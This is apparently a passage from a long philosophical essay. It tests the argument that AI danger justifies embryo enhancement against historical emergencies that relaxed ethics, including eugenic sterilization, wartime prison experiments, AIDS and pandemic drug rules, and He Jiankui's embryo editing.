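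The government appointed a committee of officials, the Inter-Departmental Committee on Physical Deterioration, which heard 68 witnesses over 26 days. Its *Fitzroy Report* (1904) shows how weak the evidence was. Army doctors examined 679,703 men between 1893 and 1902 and rejected 34.6 percent, and another 3 percent broke down or left as invalids within two years. Maurice reached 60 percent by guessing how many more men the recruiting sergeants had sent away before any doctor saw them, and nobody kept a record of those men. The overall rejection rate at medical examinations had fallen from 42 percent in 1891 to 34 percent in 1902.

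The recruits also did not represent the nation as a whole. When work was plentiful, only the poorest men applied to the army, so an economic boom could make the population look sicker. The army had become stricter about teeth, and a man who applied at several stations might be counted as rejected at each. Of 90 Glasgow factory workers who volunteered for the army or navy, 85 passed. The committee thought rejected recruits were no better a guide to the country's health than criminals were to its morals.

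The committee found no support for the belief in a general, progressive deterioration. It did find much ill health among poor city children, which its witnesses mostly blamed on hunger, overcrowding and neglect. The anatomist D. J. Cunningham said that children do not inherit the physical effects of their parents' poverty, and that better living conditions could therefore reverse these effects in one or two generations.

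The statistician Karl Pearson had announced that Britain was ceasing to breed intelligence and that no amount of training could create it. Cunningham told the committee that he did not know of "a single solid fact" supporting this claim. Two other witnesses sympathized with Pearson's view. The committee could not confirm it and suggested counting family sizes in different groups to find out.

Most of the *Fitzroy Report*'s 53 recommendations were practical, such as medical inspections at school, cleaner milk and a proper cooking grate in every family's home. In his notes to the report, Derek Gillard traces the 1906 law on school meals to its proposals. The law allowed but did not require local authorities to feed undernourished pupils, and fewer than a third were doing so by 1910–11.

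The alarm led to an inquiry and then to school dinners, but the committee also suggested that the state might take charge of people who could not live up to a decent standard. The state could send them to labour colonies, by force if necessary, and keep their children in public nurseries while the parents worked off the cost. The committee had already rejected the idea of national deterioration when it proposed this. It saw no emergency, but it recommended locking up poor people because it was confident that officials knew how they ought to live.

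### War and vaccination in *Buck v. Bell*

American eugenicists went much further than the British committee. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, according to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*. Virginia passed one in 1924 and chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old in its State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded, as the first person to sterilize under it. Officials said that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all feeble-minded.

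In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to uphold an order to sterilize Carrie Buck. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Civil War veteran, wrote for the majority that since the nation could ask its best citizens to die for it, it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who already drained its strength, "in order to prevent our being swamped with incompetence". He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes.

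Both comparisons use emergencies to justify sterilization. The 1905 vaccination case he cited arose during a smallpox outbreak in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the penalty for refusing was a five-dollar fine. Vaccination protected the person who received it as well as the neighbours. Sterilizing Buck would permanently prevent her from having more children, in order to stop hypothetical people from becoming a burden. The comparison with soldiers has the same weakness. A country under attack may have to risk its citizens' lives, but it doesn't follow that a country at peace may demand any sacrifice short of death.

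Holmes's reasoning in Buck v. Bell supports the charge about emergencies fairly well, but the procedure in the case does not. Virginia had not suspended any ordinary protection. The law required a written petition, notice to the patient and her guardian, and a hearing she could attend, and it let her appeal through two levels of state court. Holmes cited these steps as proof that Virginia had treated her fairly.

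The legal safeguards did very little for Carrie Buck. According to Milestone Documents' *Buck v. Bell*, her trial lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had a clear conflict of interest and made no attempt to defend her. The evidence about her family was also unreliable. A social worker had judged her daughter Vivian abnormal at a few months old, but Vivian later made the honour roll at school.

*Conservatorship of Valerie N.*, a later ruling that cites *Buck v. Bell*, put the number of compulsory sterilizations in the United States in the first half of the twentieth century at about 60,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that involuntary sterilizations of "feeble-minded" women did not officially end until the 1970s, and that California, which had the highest rate, sterilized prisoners, psychiatric patients and women whom officials considered bad mothers. The practice lasted about seventy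 years, in peace and war, so it is hard to explain as a panic. Fear of being swamped helped to justify it at the start, but contempt for the people sterilized and the wish to save money by discharging them from institutions must have done much to keep it going.

### A forecast that researchers checked

Pearson's question about intelligence remained open until the psychologist Raymond Cattell tested it on a very large scale. With the Eugenics Society's backing, he gave intelligence tests to 3,700 ten-year-olds in Leicester and part of rural Devon, and asked how many siblings each child had. A review signed T.A.M. of Cattell's *The Fight for Our National Intelligence* (1937) reports that brighter children generally had fewer siblings, at almost every level of ability. Cattell also tested the parents in 100 families, found that clever parents tended to have clever children, and concluded that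 poverty and malnutrition had little effect on intelligence.

If less intelligent parents had more children, and children inherited their parents' ability, average intelligence would fall. Cattell forecast a loss of about three IQ points per thirty-year generation. At that rate, the average would fall from 100 to 70 in 300 years, and half the population would count as mentally defective by the standards of his time.

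An article on the survey in The Spectator (1937) predicted that in the next generation school attainment would fall by about six months, juvenile crime would probably keep rising, and escapist best-sellers would crowd out serious novels. Most of the proposed remedies were voluntary, and some were generous. They included birth-control clinics, scholarships for able children regardless of their parents' income, and family allowances, though these were to be larger for better-paid workers. Cattell's book was harsher about the tenth of the population he called "subcultural", whom he wanted the state to identify, care for and employ in special factories.

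T.A.M. noticed a flaw in the calculation. A survey of children misses adults who have none. Suppose half of the low-scoring couples in a town have four children and the other half have none, while every high-scoring couple has two. Both groups average two children per couple. But the low-scoring children will each report three siblings and the high-scoring children only one, so low-scoring couples will seem to have twice as many children. T.A.M. thought that people of very low intelligence were relatively infertile and that Cattell had not sufficiently allowed for this.

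Scotland could check the forecast because it had tested nearly all its eleven-year-olds in 1932, for reasons unrelated to falling intelligence. Deary (2013) explains in *An intelligent Scotland* that the survey grew out of an international conference on school examinations. In 1945 the Population Investigation Committee, which was worried about the higher birth rate among manual workers, suggested repeating it. The Nuffield Foundation and the Eugenics Society helped pay for the second survey. It was chaired by Godfrey Thomson, the educational psychologist who had devised the test and handled the statistics in 1932.

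The researchers gave the second group the same test, the Moray House Test No. 12, which was mostly verbal reasoning with some numerical and spatial questions. In 1932 they had compared it with individual Stanford–Binet intelligence tests on 847 children. Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1932* gives the correlation as about 0.8, so the Moray House Test was a reasonable measure of what such intelligence tests measure. The table combines Deary's figures with those in Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1947*.

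| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date of test | 1 June 1932 | 4 June 1947 |
| Year of birth | 1921 | 1936 |
| Children tested | 87,498 | 70,805 |
| Average score out of 76 | 34.5 | 36.7 |

Cattell's rate implied a fall of 1.5 IQ points over those fifteen years. Scores instead rose by 2.2 marks, or roughly 2 IQ points. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because the researchers tested almost everyone. According to *Intelligence, education and society*, no other country has ever given intelligence tests to nearly a whole year of births. Cattell himself tested again in Leicester after thirteen years and found a small rise there too.

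The result surprised people because Scottish children from large families still tended to score lower. *A differential paradox* (Ramsden, 2007) is a history of the controversy that followed. Thomson suspected that the public had simply become more familiar with intelligence tests, and he did not think the survey had ruled out a hereditary decline. That was reasonable, since better schools, food or health could raise scores while the genetic average fell slightly. Researchers later found that scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, and they still disagree about why.

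Cattell's forecast was still wrong despite that defence, because he had predicted worse schoolwork, more crime and a coarser culture, all of which depend on the abilities people actually have. He had also dismissed the influence of the environment, which is the most likely reason that scores rose. Anyone who had restricted other people's childbearing in 1937 would have harmed them to prevent a decline that did not happen.

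### Sterilization during India's Emergency

India suspended ordinary protections first. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government imposed a national Emergency on 25 June 1975, claiming that the opposition was conspiring against it. According to the Press Information Bureau, censors vetted every newspaper from the following day, and an official inquiry found that the authorities detained nearly 35,000 people without trial.

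Family planning had been Indian government policy for decades before the Emergency, and officials had long worried that poverty and overpopulation made each other worse, as Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* explains. Population growth was not the reason for the Emergency, but the Emergency allowed officials to go further in trying to limit it. *Male sterilization and violence*, a 2026 paper, describes officials using intimidation and sometimes violence to meet their sterilization targets between April 1976 and February 1977. It counts 8.3 million sterilizations in the campaign, including 6.2 million vasectomies, up from about 1.5 million vasectomies the year before.

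NewsDrum's *Over 1.07 cr sterilised during Emergency, exceeding target of 67.4 lakh* reports figures that the Ministry of Home Affairs (2025) gave parliament from the inquiry led by the retired chief justice J. C. Shah. In 1975–76 the government aimed for about 2.5 million sterilizations and carried out 2.6 million. The next year it raised the target to nearly 4.3 million and carried out about 8.1 million. The inquiry also received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations, as well as 548 complaints that officials had sterilized unmarried people.

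Officials seem to have lost sight of the original purpose. Reuters, quoted in The Luminary, said the targets had become "something of a national game", with states encouraged to outdo one another. The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (2025) includes survivors' memories of villages where families began dressing toddlers who would normally have run about naked, because they feared the children would be sterilized.

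Indian voters removed Indira Gandhi from office in March 1977, and the inquiry began in May. Elections and a free press held the government to account once they returned, but by then officials had sterilized more than ten million people, most of whom could not have their fertility restored. The campaign also damaged family planning. Outlook India reports that the government later shifted its focus to women, for whom the operation is riskier. By 2015–16, 36 percent relied on female sterilization and 0.3 percent on male sterilization.

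### How much the alarms explain

These cases support only a weaker version of the charge. Alarm alone did not produce mass abuse in Britain, where doctors and statisticians could challenge it before the government acted. Parliament passed a law in 1913 allowing the authorities to confine people they classed as mentally defective, but it never legalized compulsory sterilization. In the United States, officials sterilized people for decades without declaring an emergency. India is the only case in which a sharp rise in coercion followed directly from the suspension of normal rules, and the government had suspended them for another reason.

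In Nazi Germany, as in India, compulsory sterilization followed an emergency declared for reasons unrelated to heredity. The government removed civil liberties by emergency decree in February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, and passed its compulsory sterilization law that July. Having silenced its opponents, it could impose a programme that eugenicists had wanted for years. The Nazis went on to murder six million Jews, far more because of racial hatred than because of any sincere mistake about the nation's health.

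Prejudice can also produce the alarm. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, warned in the 1960s about overpopulation and the spread of "inferior strains". According to *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, he suggested that the government run sterilization campaigns and make it harder for Black and poor people to become parents. Stanford's geneticists called his argument a "pseudo-scientific justification for class and race prejudice". If they were right, Shockley already believed some people should not have children when he began warning of a danger, and the danger gave him a respectable reason to give.

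Still, the crisis claims contributed to the harm. They gave officials a goal and made a grave wrong look like a modest sacrifice, as Holmes's comparison with soldiers did. They were most dangerous where the people affected could neither dispute the claim nor refuse the remedy. Buck's lawyer did not defend her, and Indian villagers had no free press to report what was happening to them. In Britain, by contrast, the Royal Colleges of Physicians and Surgeons pointed out that the army's figures did not show a growing decline.

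Unlike the people who raised these alarms, advocates of the emergency argument about AI do not claim that the population is deteriorating or want to stop anyone having children, and Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be open to everyone. The danger is also better supported than Pearson's was. But Pearson was an eminent scientist too, and many educated people thought his fear was obviously justified. If eminent people agree that a danger is real, that is a reason to investigate it, but it is weak evidence that a particular remedy would work.

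### Coercion, false beliefs and haste

Supporters of enhancement can reply that the old eugenics was wrong because it used force and rested on falsehoods, and that a voluntary programme based on good genetics would do neither. *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, a 2007 article by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, gives this reply some support. It covers the movement's worst strand, the use of coercion to stop people having children. The philosopher Stephen Kershnar summarizes Buchanan's diagnosis as bad empirical work combined with a misunderstanding of rights.

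This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the word "eugenics" settles the matter. A couple who choose among their own embryos do nothing to Carrie Buck or anyone like her. But the reply may overlook the contempt Holmes showed when he called three members of a family imbeciles and wrote that three generations of them were enough. His words would still have been contemptuous if the diagnosis had been correct and the state had only advised Buck not to have children. A society could avoid force and get its genetics right while still treating less intelligent people as a burden.

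The reply also assumes that a programme started in an emergency would stay voluntary and well informed. The historical record is mixed on whether it would stay well informed. Alarm prompted the inquiry of 1904 and the Scottish survey of 1947, and the Eugenics Society helped to pay for the survey that contradicted its fears. Frightened people can therefore be willing to look for evidence, but they may lack the patience to wait for it. Scotland took fifteen years to get its answer, even though it was lucky enough to have an earlier survey. Finding out whether enhanced people reduce the danger from AI would take longer, so advocates who believe there is no time to spare would have to act on their forecasts long before anyone could check them.

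Coercion becomes more tempting when a plan needs a certain number of people by a certain date. Suppose a government decides that 10,000 enhanced children must be born within five years, and only 3,000 couples volunteer. If enhancement is just a service to parents, 3,000 is the right number, because that is how many wanted it. If survival depends on the other 7,000, the government has a reason to offer money, then to penalize refusal, and perhaps eventually to force people to take part. Indian officials turned to force under pressure to meet targets with much lower stakes.

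In *A not so new eugenics*, Robert Sparrow identifies a similar pressure without relying on an emergency. He is responding to Julian Savulescu and John Harris, who think people are obligated to enhance their future children. Sparrow hopes they are wrong, but argues that if the obligation exists and rests on producing the best consequences, its implications are much more radical than either admits. The threat of extinction makes it harder for anyone who reasons purely from consequences to explain why parents should be free to refuse.

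Someone who takes the danger seriously can still insist on that freedom. In a 1930 lecture, Thomson, who ran the Scottish survey, called the higher birth rate among less capable people the most important social problem of the day. He had grown up poor, and he wanted every child to have an equal chance of any kind of education. In another lecture that year, he said that educating everyone according to their ability might slowly breed the highest intelligence out of the population, but he thought the country should educate them that way anyway. In 1949, still unconvinced that the danger had passed, he proposed finding bright children in poor families and giving them money to continue their studies.

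## When emergencies relaxed medical and research ethics

The eugenicists' warnings were mostly wrong, but doctors have also faced real emergencies. In wars and epidemics, governments and researchers have relaxed rules that normally protect patients and volunteers, and some of those decisions saved lives. Advocates of the emergency argument can fairly ask why the danger from AI should not justify similar exceptions.

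### Malaria at Stateville

In the last years of the Second World War, Alf Alving, a doctor at the University of Chicago, told inmates of Stateville Penitentiary in Illinois that American forces in the Pacific were losing far more men to malaria than to bullets. He wanted to infect prisoners with malaria so that he could test new drugs on them. *Making Willing Bodies* (Harcourt, 2011) reports that 487 prisoners volunteered on the first day. Ten infected mosquitoes bit each of the 432 men in the first group. Men in the comparison group got no treatment until they had run a fever of at least 102°F for five days in a row, and nearly all of them reached 106°F.

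The war weakened the usual restraints on making healthy people seriously ill and on experimenting on people who are not free to leave. The researchers relied on consent instead. They explained the experiment to eight or ten prisoners at a time, and a guard watched as each man signed a form releasing the university from responsibility. The men received between $10 and $100 and could hope for an earlier release, though it was not guaranteed. A later governor paroled 317 of them or shortened their sentences. Nathan Leopold, a notorious murderer who worked in the prison laboratory and volunteered seven times before the doctors agreed to infect him, insisted that nobody was coerced. He also admitted that he could not pass up the chance of a shorter sentence.

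Newspapers reported no deaths, but Leopold's memoir describes one that he linked to the drugs. Nobody studied the men's long-term health. The researchers also kept their strain of malaria alive by infecting psychiatric patients at another Illinois institution, and it is hard to believe those patients gave meaningful consent.

The medical results were valuable. According to *Origins and implications of neglect of G6PD deficiency and primaquine toxicity*, most of the trials leading to the discovery of primaquine, which prevents relapses of malaria, took place at Stateville. American troops were soon taking it in Korea. In 1956 the researchers found that the drug destroyed some people's red blood cells because they lacked a particular enzyme. This discovery depended on Black prisoners, whom the wartime study had excluded because the doctors thought they might be immune to malaria. *New paper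 sheds light on experience of Black prisoners*, a news report on research by the ethicists Hannah Allen and James Tabery, describes how the later studies paid these men less than white prisoners and published their initials, ages, heights and weights.

Defence lawyers for Nazi doctors on trial at Nuremberg cited the Stateville prison experiments to argue that American prison research was ethically no different from experiments in concentration camps. The comparison was badly wrong. According to *History of Human Challenge Studies*, German and Japanese researchers violently forced prisoners to take part and killed many of them, often in experiments with no sound scientific purpose. The prosecution's answer was also misleading. *Nuremberg and the Issue of Wartime Experiments on US Prisoners* (Harkness, 1996) found that the prosecution's medical expert, Andrew Ivy, called American prison research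 ethically ideal on the authority of an Illinois committee that had never met. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* later published the committee's report, and supporters of prison experiments drew on it.

The war ended in 1945, but researchers went on infecting prisoners at Stateville until the 1970s. Prison research also grew elsewhere in the United States in peacetime. In Ohio, researchers injected more than 100 inmates with live cancer cells. Public opinion then turned, and the federal government imposed much stricter rules than those before the war. ACHRE, a US advisory committee on Cold War radiation experiments, explains that researchers may now study prisoners only for a few narrow purposes, such as low-risk research on imprisonment or treatments likely to help the participants.

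Some people think the new rules went too far. In 1973, 96 of the 175 inmates of a Pennsylvania prison wrote to a newspaper to protest a ban on experiments that had helped them pay their fines. ACHRE considers it unfair to condemn research from before about 1970 merely because the participants were prisoners. The Stateville volunteers did choose to take part, and some were proud of it, but they were in a place where a little money and a chance of early release mattered far more than they would have outside. The war made it easy for everyone else to overlook this.

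### Early access to AIDS drugs

In the 1980s, AIDS patients themselves asked for looser rules on drug approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only after controlled trials, typically at least two, show that it benefits patients. Many people with AIDS expected to die before such trials finished. In 1988, hundreds of activists surrounded the agency's headquarters in protest.

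Over the next few years, the agency began letting patients take promising drugs that it had not yet approved, and it reviewed applications much faster. It reviewed AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 3.5 months, whereas the median for new drugs had been 22 months, according to Health Progress. From 1992 the agency also allowed "accelerated approval" based on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement or physical sign thought to predict whether patients will benefit. For AIDS this was usually the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell that the virus destroys. The manufacturer still had to prove a real benefit afterwards or lose the approval.

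In *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994), the agency's commissioner, David Kessler, explained how this had worked for the drug ddI. The company applied for approval with data from early studies, without comparison groups, of 170 adults and 98 children. Officials took what Kessler called a "highly unorthodox peek" at CD4 counts in a controlled trial that was still running, and approved ddI in October 1991 because it raised those counts slightly. By then more than 21,000 patients had already received it outside trials, according to FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS*. In April 1992 the company presented persuasive evidence that the drug helped patients, and the new data allowed the agency to recommend a lower, safer dose.

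Mark Harrington, an activist on the advisory panel, voted to approve the next drug, ddC, because patients were desperate, even though it did not look effective and could cause crippling nerve pain. In *TAG at 20 Part II On a Darkling Plain*, Harrington concludes that ddI's benefits were short-lived and that ddC had none. He and his colleagues at the Treatment Action Group came to think that fast approvals were leaving patients with weak drugs and no reliable information about how to use them. In 1994 they asked Kessler to require larger and longer trials before approving the next class of drugs. Other activists were furious, because people were still dying and any delay might lead to more deaths.

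The first drug in that class, saquinavir, received accelerated approval in 1995 at a dose that proved far too low to control the virus but high enough to make it resistant to similar drugs. Two much better drugs followed in March 1996, after reviews of only 2.5 and 1.5 months. Combinations including such drugs soon made AIDS a treatable disease for people who could get them, so fast review did a great deal of good once effective drugs existed.

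Accelerated approval became permanent, and companies now use it for many cancers. Its main weakness also persisted: confirmatory studies were not always under way when the agency approved a drug. Kessler had said in 1994 that the agency should do more to ensure that they were, but Congress did not give it explicit power to require this until 2022.

### Unproven treatments for Ebola

In August 2014, during the largest Ebola outbreak in history, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked a panel of experts whether doctors could offer treatments that nobody had properly tested in people. Two American aid workers had just received ZMapp, a mixture of antibodies that had protected monkeys. The panel agreed unanimously that offering such treatments was ethical in this outbreak, provided that doctors told patients what they did and did not know about the treatments, obtained informed consent and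 let patients refuse. It added that doctors had a moral duty to collect and share the results.

The people bearing the risk were already likely to die, since Ebola was killing about 70 percent of patients with known outcomes. But ZMapp was scarce, and a randomized trial did not start until 2015, when the outbreak was fading. Of the 36 patients who received the drug, 8 died, compared with 13 of the 35 who received only standard care. That looked promising, but with so few patients the difference could easily have been due to chance.

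During the next large Ebola outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a trial of 681 patients compared four treatments in 2018 and 2019. About half of those given ZMapp died, against roughly a third of those given either of two newer antibody treatments. If doctors had adopted ZMapp as the established remedy and stopped testing others, many more patients would have died. The WHO has since turned its advice into a standing framework for emergency use, which requires doctors to monitor patients and move to proper trials as soon as they can.

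Researchers also managed to run a rigorous vaccine trial during the West African outbreak. In Guinea, they vaccinated the contacts of some Ebola patients immediately and the contacts of others three weeks later, choosing at random. Starting ten days after the groups were assigned, nobody vaccinated immediately caught Ebola, while 16 people in the delayed groups did. This design gave almost everyone eligible the vaccine while showing that it worked.

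### Infecting volunteers with COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some ethicists proposed vaccinating a few dozen healthy volunteers and then exposing them to the virus. Such a trial could test a vaccine faster than waiting for thousands of people to catch the disease naturally. More than 30,000 people offered to take part.

In *Back to WHAT?* (2020), Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues opposed deliberately infecting volunteers for research. Doctors had no reliable cure for volunteers who became seriously ill and knew almost nothing about the long-term effects of infection, so they could not tell volunteers what they were agreeing to. Payment might mainly attract people who had lost their jobs. The paper also cites a British Medical Association report whose warning signs for abusive research include the beliefs that a scientific need is urgent and overriding and that the research is a national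 necessity. People who edited embryos because of the risk from AI would probably hold both beliefs.

Britain approved a Covid infection trial in February 2021. Researchers put a small dose of the virus into the noses of 36 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 29, who stayed in a London hospital for at least two weeks and received about £4,500. Two had already been exposed before the trial, and 18 of the other 34 became infected. Most had mild symptoms and none became seriously ill, though a few had not fully recovered their sense of smell after three months. The researchers found that the virus peaked about five days after exposure and that cheap home tests were good at detecting when people were infectious.

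The trial did not speed up the first vaccines, although that had been the main argument for taking the risk. Britain had begun vaccinating people in December 2020, after conventional trials with tens of thousands of participants. Over the next year, the infected volunteers did slightly worse on tests of memory and thinking than the uninfected ones, although none of them reported such problems. The finding is tentative because the trial was so small, but it supports Solbakk and colleagues' concern about unknown effects.

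This was still a much better experiment than the one at Stateville. The volunteers were free adults, so they could refuse without giving up a chance of release from prison, and an independent committee had reviewed the plan. The researchers relaxed the usual limit on risk to healthy people but kept the rules on consent and careful measurement.

### Hydroxychloroquine and the case against exceptions

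The US FDA relaxed a different rule on 28 March 2020, when it issued an emergency authorization for doctors to give hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, to hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a trial. By law, the agency needed only to find it reasonable to believe that the drug might be effective, and the evidence came mostly from laboratory work and small, poorly controlled studies. The risks to patients included dangerous heart rhythms. Many patients would have wrongly assumed that the authorization meant the drug worked. Borfitz (2020), in *Research Ethics Knocked Sideways By The Pandemic*, reports the ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman's concern about this mistake, which can also make patients less willing to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

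A large British trial, RECOVERY, settled the question within about three months. In the trial, 27 percent of patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25 percent of those given usual care. The FDA withdrew the drug's authorization on 15 June. The next day, RECOVERY's researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had reduced deaths among patients on ventilators from about 41 to 29 percent.

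In *Against pandemic research exceptionalism*, London and Kimmelman (2020) argued in May that a crisis does not excuse lower scientific standards. Research is meant to reduce uncertainty so that doctors and governments can make better decisions, and this matters more in a crisis. Poor studies also use up patients, money and attention that better ones need. If twenty teams each test the same useless drug, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will report an effect. According to McGill University's *COVID 19 treatments and vaccines*, London and Kimmelman wanted health agencies to test several treatments side by side in large trials, and individual doctors to join these trials instead of starting their own small studies.

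The scientific literature of 2020 supports their complaint. Gorman (2024), in *Early COVID-19 research is riddled with poor methods and low-quality results*, cites a comparison in which journals accepted COVID-19 papers in an average of 13 days, against 110 days for pre-pandemic papers. One study, cited more than 11,000 times, used a self-selected sample, mostly well-educated young women, and ran over 500 analyses.

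The strongest reply is that no standard of evidence is right for every situation. Waiting for proof protects people from bad treatments but also denies them good ones, which does more harm when a disease is deadly and nothing else works. *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency* argues that even the AIDS rules were too cautious for a pandemic because they restricted dying patients' access to treatments for the sake of future patients. Rushed studies can also be useful. According to *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics*, small early trials suggested that remdesivir deserved more research and that hydroxychloroquine was probably less effective than laboratory results had implied.

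Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a week, and a new drug has a 60 percent chance of cutting deaths by a fifth and a 40 percent chance of increasing them by a tenth. Giving it to everyone immediately would save 80 lives a week on average. Giving it to a random half of patients for ten weeks would save only 40 a week, so on average 400 more people would die during the trial. But doctors would then know whether to keep using the drug, which would raise the average to 120 lives saved a week. After ten more weeks, the additional lives saved would equal the 400 lost during the trial.

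The reply therefore succeeds when a trial is slow compared with the emergency, or when a patient will die before the trial ends, but not when good research is quick, as it was for hydroxychloroquine. London and Kimmelman also don't have to oppose every unusual risk. Kimmelman helped write an ethical framework for infection trials and accepts that they can be worthwhile, because an experiment can be well designed even when its volunteers take a large risk.

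International guidance has moved in the same direction. In October 2024 the World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known statement of research ethics, to make clear that its principles still apply in public health emergencies, even when people urgently need new treatments. Under the declaration, a doctor may try an unproven treatment on a patient when approved ones are inadequate and the patient cannot join a trial. The doctor must first seek expert advice and obtain consent, and researchers should later study the treatment properly. Doctors must never use this exception to avoid the protections for research participants. The declaration is not law, but many journals and ethics committees expect researchers to follow it.

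Emergencies can still change how researchers meet these standards. *Adapting research ethics for global health crises*, a 2026 review of pandemic guidelines, describes ethics committees that met online and more flexible ways of obtaining consent when people could not meet in person. An embryo-editing programme could reasonably ask for similar treatment, such as a dedicated committee that met weekly, without having to prove any less.

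### How far the precedents extend to embryos

Clinics already sell embryo selection without an emergency exception, so the precedents matter mainly for editing embryos and for making them from laboratory-grown eggs and sperm.

In the defensible cases, the people at risk were mostly free adults who agreed to take part or patients who might otherwise have died. The early ddI studies included 98 children, but they were ill and stood to gain from treatment, so their parents could consent on the same grounds as for any risky medicine. The Declaration of Helsinki allows research on people who cannot consent only if it is likely to benefit them or carries minimal risk. Editing an embryo to prevent a fatal disease might meet the first condition if the parents had no healthy embryo to implant, but editing a healthy embryo for intelligence would be hard to justify under either.

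IVF is a better precedent for supporters of enhancement. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who were developing the technique, partly because it wanted more safety research in primates. They continued with private money, and the first IVF baby was born in 1978. She could not consent, and nobody could be sure she would be healthy. More than ten million IVF births have followed, and many of those people would not exist if regulators had demanded decades of proof.

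This is a good argument against requiring certainty before trying any new reproductive technique. But Edwards and Steptoe were helping a couple who could not otherwise conceive, and they did not alter the embryo's DNA. IVF also shows that a new technique can win acceptance because parents want it, without anyone claiming that humanity is in danger.

The defensible exceptions were also easier to correct. The FDA withdrew hydroxychloroquine's authorization after eleven weeks, and ddI's manufacturer produced evidence of a benefit about six months after approval. An embryo programme would have to rely on surrogate endpoints for decades before it had comparable results. Kessler warned about such endpoints with an example from heart medicine. Doctors knew that people with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die after a heart attack, so they expected drugs that suppressed them to save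 lives. When researchers tested this, the drugs were associated with a 250 percent increase in deaths.

A high polygenic score is a surrogate for intelligence, and intelligence is a surrogate for the ability and willingness to reduce the danger from AI. The FDA allowed AIDS drugs to rely on one surrogate, but it required companies to check the result afterwards and stop selling any drug that failed. An embryo programme would rely on two surrogates, and nobody could withdraw an edit that failed.

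The precedents more strongly support research on enhancing adults, who could accept a higher risk than usual, as the young people in the British infection trial did. A treatment might still cause permanent brain damage, but researchers could stop if the volunteers got worse.

### He Jiankui

He Jiankui evaded review even though there was no emergency. In 2018 he edited embryos for couples in which the father had HIV and the mother did not. He tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to enter cells, so the children would be resistant to the virus. But doctors could already prevent a father from infecting his child by washing the sperm before fertilization. The children therefore faced the risks of editing in return for protection against an infection they might never have encountered.

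The parents signed a consent form that described the experiment as an AIDS vaccine project. They also received free fertility treatment, a powerful inducement because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction. A Chinese court later found that He and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents and deceived doctors into unknowingly implanting edited embryos.

A competent review committee would probably have stopped He Jiankui's experiment. The edits did not reproduce the natural CCR5 variant that protects some people from HIV. One of the twin girls appeared to have at least one unchanged copy of the gene, so she could probably still catch the virus. He Jiankui knew about the unchanged copy before the embryo was implanted. His data also suggested that the embryos were mosaics, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edits. A third edited child was born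 to another couple in 2019.

Other scientists learned very little from He Jiankui's experiment. He never published the full results in a scientific journal, and outsiders cannot check his later statements that the children are healthy, partly because the girls deserve privacy. China tightened its laws. In 2020, an international commission concluded that nobody should use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. Even then, it recommended limiting the first uses to serious single-gene diseases in couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child otherwise.

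If He Jiankui had acted because he believed there was an AI emergency, his motive would have been more impressive, but the parents would have been no better informed and the edits no more accurate. Kessler and the WHO panel changed the rules openly, stated conditions and asked for the results. A company that moved abroad to edit embryos in secret because it feared AI would be following He's example instead.

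## Having children in order to solve a problem

Even if an embryo programme were safe and open to review, its founders would be making children to deal with a danger the children did nothing to create. Many people think this is wrong in itself. A girl who learned that the founders had chosen or edited her embryo so that she could work on AI alignment might say they had used her. Supporters cannot answer her just by pointing to the lives she might save, because her complaint is about how the founders treated her.

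### Using someone and merely using them

The objection comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. The word "merely" matters, because people use one another all the time. *Treating Persons as Means*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of waiters, who use customers to earn tips while the customers use the waiters to get a meal. On one account, we use someone if we do something to them in pursuit of an aim and intend their presence or participation to help achieve it. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a falling child doesn't use the spectator, because the spectator is only in the way. On this account, a programme that needs its children to do research clearly uses them.

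Philosophers disagree about when having a child to solve a problem becomes merely using the child. In Kant's example, a borrower falsely promises to repay a loan, and the lender cannot share the borrower's aim. "Cannot" can be understood in several ways. It might mean that sharing the aim would be irrational because it would defeat other goals the lender won't give up. In that sense, an enhanced child could easily share the aim of human survival, since she would presumably want to survive too.

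The philosopher Christine Korsgaard asks instead whether we have prevented the other person from choosing whether to contribute. This test may be too strict, since lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain give him no choice about helping them, yet hardly seem to wrong him. But it is useful for thinking about enhancement, because the answer differs for the work and the risk. An edited child can decide as an adult whether to do alignment research, as long as nobody has hidden the plan from her or will punish her for refusing. She cannot decide whether to accept the risk of an untested edit, because the laboratory took that risk before she could choose. If doctors then learn from her health how to edit later embryos more safely, she has contributed to the plan whatever career she picks. The first edited children therefore have a stronger claim than later ones that others merely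 used them.

### Procreative altruism

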